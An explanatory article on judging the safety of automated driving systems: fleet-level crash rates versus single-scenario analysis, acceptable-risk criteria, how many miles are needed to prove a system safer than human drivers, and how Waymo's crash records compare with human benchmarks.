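# Macroscopic and microscopic safety evaluation of automated driving: crash rates and traffic measures against the analysis of single scenarios

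## What do macroscopic and microscopic evaluation mean?

An automated driving system drives a car without a human watching the road. Engineers, regulators and researchers judge the safety of such systems in two ways. Macroscopic evaluation measures averages, such as crashes per million miles over a whole fleet, or the effect of automated cars on traffic across a road network. Microscopic evaluation examines single encounters, such as one car pulling in front of another, and how close each came to a collision. The two can lead to different conclusions. A fleet with a low crash rate may still handle one kind of encounter badly, and a system that passes every track test may still crash often in traffic.

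### Systems, levels and driving conditions

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling (UN News, 2026).

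The SAE scale has six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance and partial automation), the car does part of the driving while a human supervises. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over when it fails or leaves its permitted conditions. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state without help, and a Level 5 system can do so wherever a human could drive. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have features at several levels. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

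The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, places, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to drive. *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing of Automated Driving* (Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a narrow domain for a collision-avoidance function, limited to urban intersections in daylight at no more than 58 km/h. A safety result holds for the domain in which it was obtained and may not hold outside it.

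### One cut-in

An invented example illustrates most of the distinctions. A robotaxi is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a car from the next lane pulls in 6 metres ahead of it at 9 metres per second and holds that speed. The robotaxi takes 0.4 seconds to respond, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, hard enough to press a passenger into the seat belt. The gap has shrunk to 0.6 metres by the time the two speeds match. A van behind the robotaxi also brakes in time, and the trip continues without a collision.

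A scene is a snapshot of the road, the road users and their states at one moment, such as when the other car crosses the lane marking. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as the whole cut-in, from the first sideways drift until the cars' speeds match. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (Zipfl, Zöllner and colleagues, 2022) takes both definitions from ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has broken.

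In macroscopic evaluation, exposure is the amount of driving that a count of events covers, usually measured in vehicle miles or kilometres. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure.

### Average risk and the risk in one scene

*Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Junietz, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines macroscopic risk as the average risk of a vehicle or of a fleet of identical vehicles, such as the rate of fatal accidents. It defines microscopic risk as the risk in a single traffic scene.

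Macroscopic risk is calculated from the number of accidents and the distance driven. Junietz uses the term "safety performance", taken from Walther Wachenfeld, an earlier Darmstadt researcher, for the average distance driven until an accident occurs. Its reciprocal is the accident frequency per kilometre. If a fleet drives 50 million kilometres and has 20 accidents, its safety performance is 2.5 million kilometres and its accident frequency is 0.4 per million kilometres. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which accidents are counted, since the same fleet will have different values for accidents with injuries and accidents with deaths.

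Assessing microscopic risk requires a description of one scene. According to the thesis, this description can be complete only in simulation. On a real road it is partial and uncertain, and it depends on who or what observed the scene. The robotaxi's log, for example, contains positions estimated by its sensors. An error of half a metre in those estimates would matter a good deal, because the robotaxi had only 0.6 metres to spare.

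Both terms are still in use. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and*, adopt them with Junietz's definitions. They study residual risk, the risk that remains after a manufacturer has put its safety measures in place. In their account, evaluating it involves quantifying the macroscopic risk, and they assign microscopic risk to scenario-based testing. The use of "microscopic" has loosened since 2019, as they apply it to the risk in a single scene or scenario, and Schütt and colleagues had already paraphrased Junietz's thesis in terms of scenarios. This looser usage is sensible because the danger of the cut-in lies in the whole second and a half more than in any one instant.

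Betschinske and colleagues also work through an example involving hard braking, in which an emergency braking system sometimes brakes unnecessarily and a car behind may run into the vehicle. Under a criterion from the standard ISO 21448, such braking should be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year gives the average distance between collisions for human drivers. The criterion is conservative in one respect, since not every unintended braking leads to a collision.

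A macroscopic figure averages events over exposure, and those events need not be crashes. An operator could publish hard brakings per million kilometres, and the total would then include the robotaxi's stop. But a hard-braking rate is not a crash rate, and a cautious system might well brake hard more often and crash less.

### Risk, severity and criticality

Engineers usually define risk as frequency times severity, so adding up accidents of different kinds requires weights. Junietz attributes a factor of ten between categories to the standard ISO 26262, so an accident with injuries weighs ten times as much as one without, and a fatal accident weighs a hundred times as much.

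The choice of weights can determine which of two fleets is rated safer. Suppose accidents without injury, with injuries and with deaths have weights of 1, 10 and 100. If fleet A has 1,000, 100 and 10 of these accidents per billion kilometres, its weighted total is 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. If fleet B has 2,500, 40 and 5, its total is 2,500 + 400 + 500 = 3,400. Fleet B is rated riskier, but many people would still choose it because it has half as many fatal accidents.

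The problem matters for automated driving because automation may change the mix of accidents as well as their number. Junietz describes two ways this could happen. Slow manoeuvres that other drivers do not expect could add minor collisions without affecting severe ones. A system that fails to detect an obstacle only at high speed would not brake before the impact, which could add severe crashes while the number of minor ones stayed the same. The simple product also leaves out several factors that affect how people judge a risk, including a special aversion to very severe accidents and the lack of control over the danger.

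For a single scene, likelihood replaces frequency. The risk in the cut-in is the probability that such a scene ends in a collision, times the harm that the collision would do. The robotaxi's log doesn't show that probability, because the event happened only once and ended without contact.

The log can be used to calculate criticality, which Junietz defines as closeness to a potential collision, in time or in space, or as the size of the driving reaction needed to prevent an accident. When the other car pulled in, the two cars would have collided in one second if neither had changed speed. A criticality metric calculates this time from the cars' positions and motions, but it doesn't measure the probability of a collision. The result is the same for an alert driver, who may avoid a collision in nearly every such scene, and a distracted driver, who may do so in far fewer.

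Every risk metric is also a criticality metric, because a number that gives the risk in a scene also describes how critical the scene is. But a criticality metric need not contain any information about risk or accident probability. People often confuse the two, usually by setting a threshold, labelling every scene beyond it "critical" and then treating the number of critical scenes as if it measured danger.

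A second gap is that the metrics in the thesis describe the braking and steering a scene demands, but not how hard the scene was to perceive. Junietz's example is a sandstorm, in which driving straight ahead may remain easy although the driver can barely see. The argument for leaving perception out is that its failures surface later as risky action, since a system that detects an obstacle late will have to brake hard. That seems right for measurement, but it also means that hard braking has at least two possible explanations. The other car may have left no room, or the robotaxi may have been slow to detect it, and the criticality score alone can't be used to tell which happened.

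### What each kind of evaluation records

A crash statistic does not record the cut-in, because there was no contact. The few hundred metres of that stretch of road still count towards the exposure, like any uneventful metres, so the crash rate falls very slightly. If the van had touched the robotaxi's bumper, the number of crashes would have risen by one, but a plain count would not show that a car had cut in.

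A scenario analysis starts from the log and keeps nearly all of its detail, including the 6-metre gap, the two speeds, the 0.4-second delay, the braking, the 0.6 metres that remained and the position of the van. An analyst can then change one value and run the case again. The robotaxi used up 5.4 metres of the gap before the speeds matched, so with the same response, the two cars would have collided if the other car had pulled in 5 metres ahead. Halving the delay would have left 1.8 metres instead of 0.6.

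The analyst can also ask whether the robotaxi endangered others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that an assessment must include this. In their example of an aggressive cut-in, braking hard may avoid a collision with the car in front but cause one with the car behind, and the assessment has to include both outcomes. They also consider what happened before the cut-in, which the vehicle might have avoided by not lingering in its neighbour's blind spot.

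None of this shows how often a car pulls in 6 metres ahead of a robotaxi, which could be every day or once in the life of the fleet.

### Two other uses of the same words

Traffic engineers still commonly use "macroscopic" and "microscopic" in their own sense, to describe levels of simulation. Schütt and colleagues describe a macroscopic traffic simulation as one that treats traffic as a fluid. The quantities of interest are flow (vehicles per hour past a point), density (vehicles per kilometre of road) and mean speed. A microscopic simulation models each vehicle separately, with its own position, speed and acceleration. A mesoscopic simulation, between the two, treats vehicles as particles without individual traits, while a nanoscopic simulation, below the microscopic level, models each vehicle as several coupled parts. Zipfl and colleagues describe a highway score by Hallerbach and others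 that uses related terms. Its macroscopic part calculates density from flow and average speed, while its microscopic part is based on speeds on the stretch of road around one car.

The cut-in could have a macroscopic effect in this sense even without a crash. If a dozen drivers behind the van slow down in turn, the mean speed on that stretch drops for a while.

Schütt and colleagues propose using the terms in a third way, to grade the quality of tests. When a driving system is being tested, a result is nanoscopic if it covers one time step, microscopic if it covers a time interval, and macroscopic if it covers a set of intervals. The gap between the robotaxi and the other car at a given instant would be nanoscopic. The smallest gap during the cut-in, 0.6 metres, would be microscopic, and the share of many simulated cut-ins that ended in a collision would be macroscopic. Junietz's single scene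 would be nanoscopic under this scheme.

In their example, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses. They vary the car's maximum speed, the pedestrian's crossing time and the starting distance in even steps, which makes 600 combinations. The share of those runs that end in a collision would be macroscopic in their sense, the top grade, but it would not be a crash rate in traffic, because the combinations do not occur equally often in real traffic.

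From here on, "macroscopic" means an average over a fleet or over traffic, and "microscopic" means a single scene or scenario. This follows Junietz's usage, extended slightly to include scenarios. Flow, density and mean speed are called traffic measures. Mixing the terms is hard to avoid completely, because a microscopic traffic simulation can produce a macroscopic crash rate if it runs long enough.

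### Why both kinds exist

Macroscopic risk is hard to measure directly, according to Junietz, because accidents are so rare in today's traffic that a test fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to record enough of them. Schütt and colleagues add that any change to the system means repeating the whole test, and developers change their software all the time. Critical scenes are far more common than accidents, so a shorter drive yields plenty of them. But Junietz also points out that their number alone is not enough to determine accident risk. Estimating that risk takes further assumptions about how critical scenes turn into collisions.

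Liu and colleagues write the relation down in one line. Let *x* be a driving situation, *P(x)* the distribution of situations in ordinary traffic, and *A* a crash. Then

*P(A)* = E[*P(A | x)*], with *x* drawn from *P(x)*.

The overall crash probability is the average of the crash probabilities in single situations, each weighted by how often the situation arises. By studying the cut-in, an analyst can learn something about *P(A | x)*, the crash probability in that one situation *x*, but nothing about *P(x)*, how often it arises. A crash rate estimates the overall probability, but an analyst cannot tell from it which situations contributed.

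Their assessment therefore has two parts. One resembles a driving licence test, with preset scenarios that the system passes or fails. The other estimates a crash rate by putting the system into simulated traffic, making dangerous events more frequent and correcting the result for that change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both parts to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system had 6 of the 14 competencies on their list. Its crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average for human drivers. Developers need the first part to find out which eight competencies are missing, and the second to find out how dangerous the system is, since a system that lacks eight competencies could be twice as dangerous as a human driver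 or 1,000 times as dangerous.

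## How low must the crash rate be, and how many miles would show it?

A system that crashes 1,000 times as often as human drivers fails any reasonable standard. The decision is harder when the system's crash rate is close to that of human drivers. Regulators then need a limit on the average crash rate, and the developer has to drive enough miles to show that its fleet stays below that limit.

### Criteria for an acceptable rate

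In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry wrote that automated systems should be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm" relative to human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Junietz takes the word "promise" to leave room for systems whose advantage can be proven only after launch.

Railway engineers have older criteria, collected in the European standard EN 50126. One is GAMAB, short for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("generally at least as good as"). Under GAMAB, a new system may carry no more risk than the one it replaces. For a car that drives itself on the Autobahn, the existing system is human driving there, with one fatal crash per 660 million km. GAMAB is slightly weaker than a positive risk balance, since equal risk is enough. It provides no risk limit where no comparable system exists yet.

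Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) needs no reference system. People are least likely to die at about age ten, when the yearly risk in Germany is around 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under MEM, a single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, because everyone lives with the risks of many systems.

The third principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), has two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one needs no further reduction. In between, the developer must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes unreasonable. EN 50126 doesn't give values for the limits. Junietz takes them from an engineering consultancy, which puts the upper limit near the yearly risk of dying on the road (10⁻⁴) and the lower one near the risk of being struck by lightning (10⁻⁷).

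Some of these limits are per year and others per kilometre. To convert between them, Junietz assumes that a person travels 4,000 km a year on the Autobahn.

| Criterion | Yearly risk of death per person | Equivalent on the Autobahn |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper limit | 10⁻⁴ | one fatal crash per 40 million km |
| GAMAB | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | one per 660 million km |
| MEM, one twentieth | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | one per 1.6 billion km |
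| ALARP, lower limit | 10⁻⁷ | one per 40 billion km |

Junietz finds the principles broadly consistent but concedes that the range is wide. The wide range seems more important, as the strictest and loosest values differ by a factor of 1,000. The conversion also depends on how much people travel. For someone who covers 8,000 km a year, a system would have to be twice as safe per kilometre to stay within the same MEM limit, while the GAMAB limit per kilometre would not change.

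### Users, passers-by and society

Average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human driving in some region kills 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If automated cars covering the same distance killed 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians, total deaths would fall from 100 to 70 and the risk balance would be positive. But the risk to pedestrians would rise by half, and they benefit little from the technology.

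Junietz sets separate limits for users, passers-by and society as a whole. He starts from research, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, on the risks people accept. It suggests that people tolerate a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 100 in activities they choose, about 1 in 100,000 at work, and about 1 in a million where they have no choice. In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (2019), Junietz, Steininger and Winner suggest dividing such values by four, in line with the fall in mortality since then. Much of the research grew out of disputes over nuclear power, so applying it to cars is something of a guess.

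For users, Junietz adds the MEM allowance to today's Autobahn risk. The sum is 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one fatal crash per 465 million km, which is about 40% worse than human driving on the same roads. He justifies the extra risk by the benefit to users, but a fleet at this limit would not have a positive risk balance.

For passers-by, he counts only new kinds of accident, such as those a software fault or cyberattack could cause. The yearly limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. While automated cars are rare, a passer-by seldom meets one, so each car can be more dangerous without breaking the limit. The permitted rate is 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ per kilometre divided by *η*, the penetration rate (the share of vehicles that drive themselves). At 10% penetration this allows one such fatal crash per 1.6 billion km, and at 100% one per 16 billion km.

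Society's limit concerns the total number of deaths. Junietz fits a falling curve to the rate of fatal crashes on the Autobahn since 2010 and measures how far single years stray from it. The standard deviation *σ* is 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per kilometre, or about 23 fatal crashes a year. At the start, automated cars may push the total one standard deviation above the curve. At full penetration, it must be three standard deviations below. The permitted rate for the automated cars is then

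*λ*(society) = *λ*(trend) + *σ* (1 − 4*η*)/*η*.

The allowance is large while *η* is small, falls to zero at 25% and is negative above that. After 30 years, with only automated cars on the road, one fatal crash per 3.4 billion km would be acceptable, about five times the present distance between fatal crashes.

In Junietz's summary, the limits for passers-by and society become stricter than the users' limit at a penetration rate of about 12%, but the exact point is doubtful. An earlier chapter of the thesis gives about 10%, and the formula for passers-by alone crosses the users' limit at about 3%. The 3% figure agrees with Junietz and colleagues, who put the crossing at 1.6 million automated vehicles in Germany. The two limits are only loosely comparable in any case, because one covers all fatal crashes and the other covers only new kinds.

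### Adding up crashes of different severity

All of these limits concern deaths. Including other crashes requires weighting them by severity, for example with the factor of ten between severity levels from ISO 26262. According to the Autobahn figures in Junietz, human drivers have a fatal crash every 660 million km, one with severe injuries every 53.2 million, one with lighter injuries every 12.5 million and one without injuries every 7.5 million. With weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, these crashes add roughly 1,520, 1,880, 800 and 133 to the weighted total per billion kilometres.

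A fleet could double its crashes without injuries and raise the total by only 3%. More troubling, a 20% decrease in crashes with severe injuries (376 points) would almost cancel out a 25% increase in fatal crashes (380 points). Junietz defends the factor of ten because it fits the frequencies in today's traffic, and does not claim that a death is exactly ten times as bad as a severe injury. But the factor fits only at the top of the scale. Fatal crashes are 12 times rarer than crashes with severe injuries, which are only about four times rarer than crashes with lighter injuries.

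Wachenfeld proposed using money instead, with each category weighted by its average cost to the German economy. Junietz objects that less property damage could then offset more deaths. Another option is to require the same percentage reduction in every category, but a fleet that killed nobody and had as many minor crashes as human drivers would fail that test. Junietz prefers to let fewer deaths make up for more injuries or more damage, but never the reverse, and he cites the German constitution's protection of life and physical integrity in support. This rule would reject the 25% increase in fatal crashes. It seems the most defensible option, although it doesn't specify how many extra injuries one saved life may offset.

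### How far a fleet must drive without a crash

Once there is a limit, the developer has to show that the fleet meets it. If crashes happen independently of one another and at a constant rate, the number of crashes in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. For a fleet with *λ* crashes per kilometre that drives *s* kilometres, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

*P*(*k*) = (*λs*)ᵏ e^(−*λs*) / *k*!

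With *k* = 0 this becomes e^(−*λs*), the probability of no crash. Suppose the fleet is only as safe as human drivers, who have one crash per reference distance *D*, so that *λ* = 1/*D*. It might still complete the test without a crash by luck. To limit the probability of this to 5%, the distance must satisfy e^(−*s*/*D*) = 0.05, which gives *s* = *D* × ln 20, or almost exactly 3*D*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

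For fatal crashes on the Autobahn, the distance needed is three times 660 million km, or about 2 billion km. A developer whose fleet drives that far without a fatal crash can state with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. The 95% means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would pass this test only one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular fleet is safer, which also depends on what was known about the fleet beforehand.

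*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for the United States. US traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 92 million miles. Three times that distance is 275 million miles, which a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover. Waymo's driverless mileage is now of the same order. The American distance is less than a quarter of the German one, mainly because it is based on all roads, while the German one is based on motorways, which are safer per kilometre. The American calculation also counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can cause several deaths.

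A fleet needs to drive at least three reference distances, and three is enough only if it has had no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash it needs 4.7 for the same confidence, and with two it needs 6.3.

### When the system is safer but not perfect

A real system will have some fatal crashes, even if it is much safer than human drivers. Suppose it is twice as safe. Over ten reference distances, human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average and the automated fleet five. The probability that human drivers would have five or fewer by chance is 6.7%, slightly too high to rule out luck. At 10.5 reference distances, it falls to 5%. The test must therefore cover about ten times the reference distance. On the Autobahn, this is more than 6.6 billion km, the figure that Junietz takes from Wachenfeld and Winner.

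Even this distance may be too short, because the fleet could by chance have more crashes than expected. A system twice as safe has only a 57% chance of passing at that distance. For an 80% chance, it would have to drive about 19 reference distances, or nearly 13 billion km.

The smaller the advantage, the longer the proof takes. Kalra and Paddock use an approximation that works when the expected number of crashes is above about 30. If *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ the true rate of the automated fleet, the required distance is

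*n* = *λ*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁))².

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the fleet passes if it really is better. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to show it, and one with 5% fewer would need 215 billion, about 7% of what all Americans drive in a year.

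### Injuries and minor crashes

More frequent events need less driving. Kalra and Paddock give the distances for three kinds of event.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event, for 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

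On the Autobahn, the rule of three gives a required distance of 160 million km for crashes with severe injuries and about 22 million km for those without injuries. Comparisons therefore become possible first for minor crashes and injuries. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite an early comparison which found that the cars might have fewer crashes with property damage than human drivers, but which was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

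Counting all crashes gives a quicker answer than counting deaths, but it is less certain in one respect, because police learn of nearly every death but not of every minor crash. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises the human rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A fleet that recorded all of its crashes and had 300 per 100 million miles would be 58% above the lower human figure but 21% below the higher one.

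Results for minor crashes also don't automatically apply to fatal ones. Christer Hydén, a Swedish traffic researcher, observed that minor and fatal crashes tend to decrease together in ordinary traffic. Junietz warns that this may not hold for automated cars, as in the earlier example of a car that overlooks obstacles only at high speed.

### When the crash rate changes during the count

All of these distances are based on a constant crash rate, but developers update the software, enter new cities and add new types of road while the miles are being counted.

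If the fleet drives *s*₁ kilometres at crash rate *λ*₁, then *s*₂ kilometres at rate *λ*₂, the total number of crashes is still Poisson distributed, with mean *λ*₁*s*₁ + *λ*₂*s*₂. But this pooled count is evidence about the average rate over all versions and places, weighted by distance, and it may provide little evidence about the version now on the road.

In an invented example, a fleet drives 2 billion km on the Autobahn without a fatal crash, the last 500 million km with new software. By the rule of three, the full distance is just enough to show a rate below that of human drivers. For the new software alone, the developer can exclude only rates above one fatal crash per 167 million km, nearly four times the human rate. The new software could therefore be much safer than human drivers or nearly four times as dangerous.

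Pooling miles across versions is justified if no update makes the system worse, because the average crash rate is then an upper limit for the latest version. Most updates are probably improvements, but an update can also introduce a new fault, which is what the developer wants to find out. Restarting the count after every update is excessive, since earlier miles remain relevant after a corrected map or a new screen layout. A reasonable compromise is to publish both the pooled rate and the rate since the last major change, and to use other tests to check for new faults. Comparing versions by crashes alone is slow, because confirming a change in performance takes many millions of miles, as Kalra and Paddock point out.

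Changing where a fleet drives has a similar effect. Suppose a system has one crash per million km in suburbs and four in city centres. If the fleet shifts from 10% city driving to 50%, its average rises from 1.3 to 2.5 crashes per million km, although the software is the same. The human benchmark has to reflect the same mixture. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short message to a mailing list on system safety, Thomas (2016) wrote that another member's estimate of the mileage holds if the automated cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

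The death rate with human drivers also changes over time. In the United States it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so an automated fleet with a rate just below the 1994 figure would have had a higher rate than human drivers in 2013.

The assumption that crashes are independent is also doubtful, because thousands of cars with the same software share its faults. If a fault causes crashes in heavy snow, several may happen on the same day, while in a year with little snow the fault would go unnoticed. The Poisson distribution then understates the uncertainty, and a crash-free record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

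In December 2025, contributors to the same mailing list disagreed about how useful Kalra and Paddock's calculation still is. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, called their paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, saw nothing dated in its questions or answers and expected similar numbers from Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior knowledge. The two positions are compatible, because Ladkin defends the result that a short record proves little and Koopman doubts that even a long one proves acceptable safety.

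### Deployment before proof

If proving that the crash rate is low enough takes billions of kilometres, only cars in ordinary use will drive that far. Wachenfeld therefore proposes a risk-limited introduction, in which the manufacturer sells a small number of cars, monitors their crashes, and sells more as the uncertainty about their safety shrinks.

Figures from Junietz illustrate how such a rule might work. He assumes 10 million km of testing without a fatal crash before launch. By the rule of three, this excludes only rates above one fatal crash per 3.3 million km, about 200 times the human rate on the Autobahn. Suppose regulators will tolerate 23 fatal crashes a year in that worst case, a number equal to his standard deviation. At 4,000 km per car per year, the manufacturer may then sell about 19,000 cars. If these drive for a year without a fatal crash, the worst-case rate falls enough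 to allow about 165,000 cars. If they have one fatal crash in that year, the limit would be about 104,000.

The last figure shows a weakness in this simple version. One fatal crash in the 86 million km driven by then is almost eight times the human rate, yet the fleet could still grow fivefold. A human-driven fleet would have a 12% chance of at least one fatal crash in that distance, so regulators could not conclude from that one crash that the system was worse. A cap on total harm protects society from a catastrophe but not the people who ride in the cars. To protect them, a second rule would have to stop sales once the evidence against the system became strong enough.

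The answer depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Junietz assumes that users will consider a system safe until the statistics show otherwise, while society will consider it unsafe until the statistics show that it is safe. He simulates a 30-year introduction under these assumptions. A system that just meets the users' limit and never improves loses society's approval after about four years. One that starts at the same limit but reduces its crash rate by 10% a year keeps that approval throughout. Counting near-crashes as well could show sooner how safe a system is, provided that they predict crashes.

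Each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate at first than the aircraft already in service, but the lowest rate after five to ten years, according to Airbus figures cited by Junietz and colleagues. The early accidents added little to the total because few of the new aircraft were flying. This suggests that a high accident rate in a technology's first year is not necessarily a reason to reject it, although the comparison is imperfect because a driverless car has no equivalent of the pilots who supervise an airliner's automation.

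Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, argued in 2017 for deploying automated cars early. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment replaces some human driving sooner, and road experience helps developers improve the system faster. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all their short-term scenarios and all their long-term ones. The gain was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra also argues against waiting for flawless cars.

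The argument depends on continued improvement after launch, without which most of the later reduction in deaths would not happen. Junietz also compares automated cars with medicines. The patient who risks a drug's side effects is usually the person it may cure, whereas a pedestrian killed by an early automated car gains nothing from the lives that later cars save. He questions whether society may shift risk onto others in this way.

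A small safety advantage is also hard to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet 10% safer than human drivers would have to cover about 51 billion miles to show any advantage in deaths, while a fleet 75% safer could do so in roughly 700 million. The policy that saves the most lives in the model requires only the 10% improvement, which is the hardest to confirm from deaths. A regulator who adopted it would therefore have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and tests of single scenarios.

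## What do fleet crash records show when compared with human drivers?

Waymo is the only operator that has published enough driverless mileage to compare its injuries and minor crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison is between the fleet's crashes per mile and human drivers' crashes per mile, and nearly all the disagreement is about which crashes and miles to count for each.

### Where the counts come from

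The fleet's crash data come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its Standing General Order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The order defines a crash as any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

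Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), now in force, is narrower. A company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, the company reports a crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA wanted to filter out many of the cases in which somebody else hits a stationary automated car, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

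Because of this change, crash reports from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. A fleet that drove exactly as before would file fewer reports after that date, and its own cars would be the striking vehicle in a larger share of them.

The reports have other weaknesses as statistics. Two companies often reported the same crash, as General Motors did with Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, and Waymo did with the contractor that handled its test drivers. According to NHTSA, some companies also classified Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse. The agency collects the reports to find defects and says the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

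The US federal crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its own mileage figures, so every Waymo crash rate depends on them, including the rates that outside researchers calculate. For human drivers, researchers take crash counts from state databases of police reports and mileage from government traffic estimates.

### Matching place, road and vehicle

Researchers match the human benchmark (the crash rate they compare the fleet with) to the fleet's roads in different ways. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) drew their benchmark from the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They removed freeways from both the human crashes and the human miles because driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways during the study period. They kept all vehicle types because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban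 mileage.

Waymo matches more finely in its own comparisons. It uses only passenger vehicles on surface streets, takes data from the counties where it operates, and then weights each small area by the share of its own driving there. If *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i* and *hᵢ* is the human crash rate in that area, the benchmark is

*H* = Σ *wᵢhᵢ*.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in its suburbs, and do 30% of their driving in the centre. Their average is then 2.9. For a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the weighted benchmark would be 4.4. A fleet with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be worse than human drivers by the plain average but better by the weighted one.

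Both methods leave some differences between robotaxis and human drivers unadjusted. Crash rates are higher late at night, but mileage data for human drivers don't record the time of day. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which may only mean that robotaxis drive more at night. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit is unknown for another 24% of human crashes). The human benchmark therefore seems to include much faster roads, where impacts are harder, even when freeways are excluded.

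### Crashes that human drivers never report

NHTSA estimates that Americans do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, or most crashes that cause only property damage. Waymo cites both 60% and 69.7% as the unreported share of property-damage crashes. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has sensors that record even very light contact, and it has a legal duty to report crashes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

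The benchmark for human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. University of Michigan researchers used records from leased cars to estimate that human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco crash once every 15,414 miles. That is 65 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 in police data for the wider urban area. Cruise used the higher figure when it announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suspect that the Michigan researchers counted some crashes twice, but double counting could hardly explain a 27-fold difference. Most of the difference presumably comes from minor crashes that nobody reports to the police.

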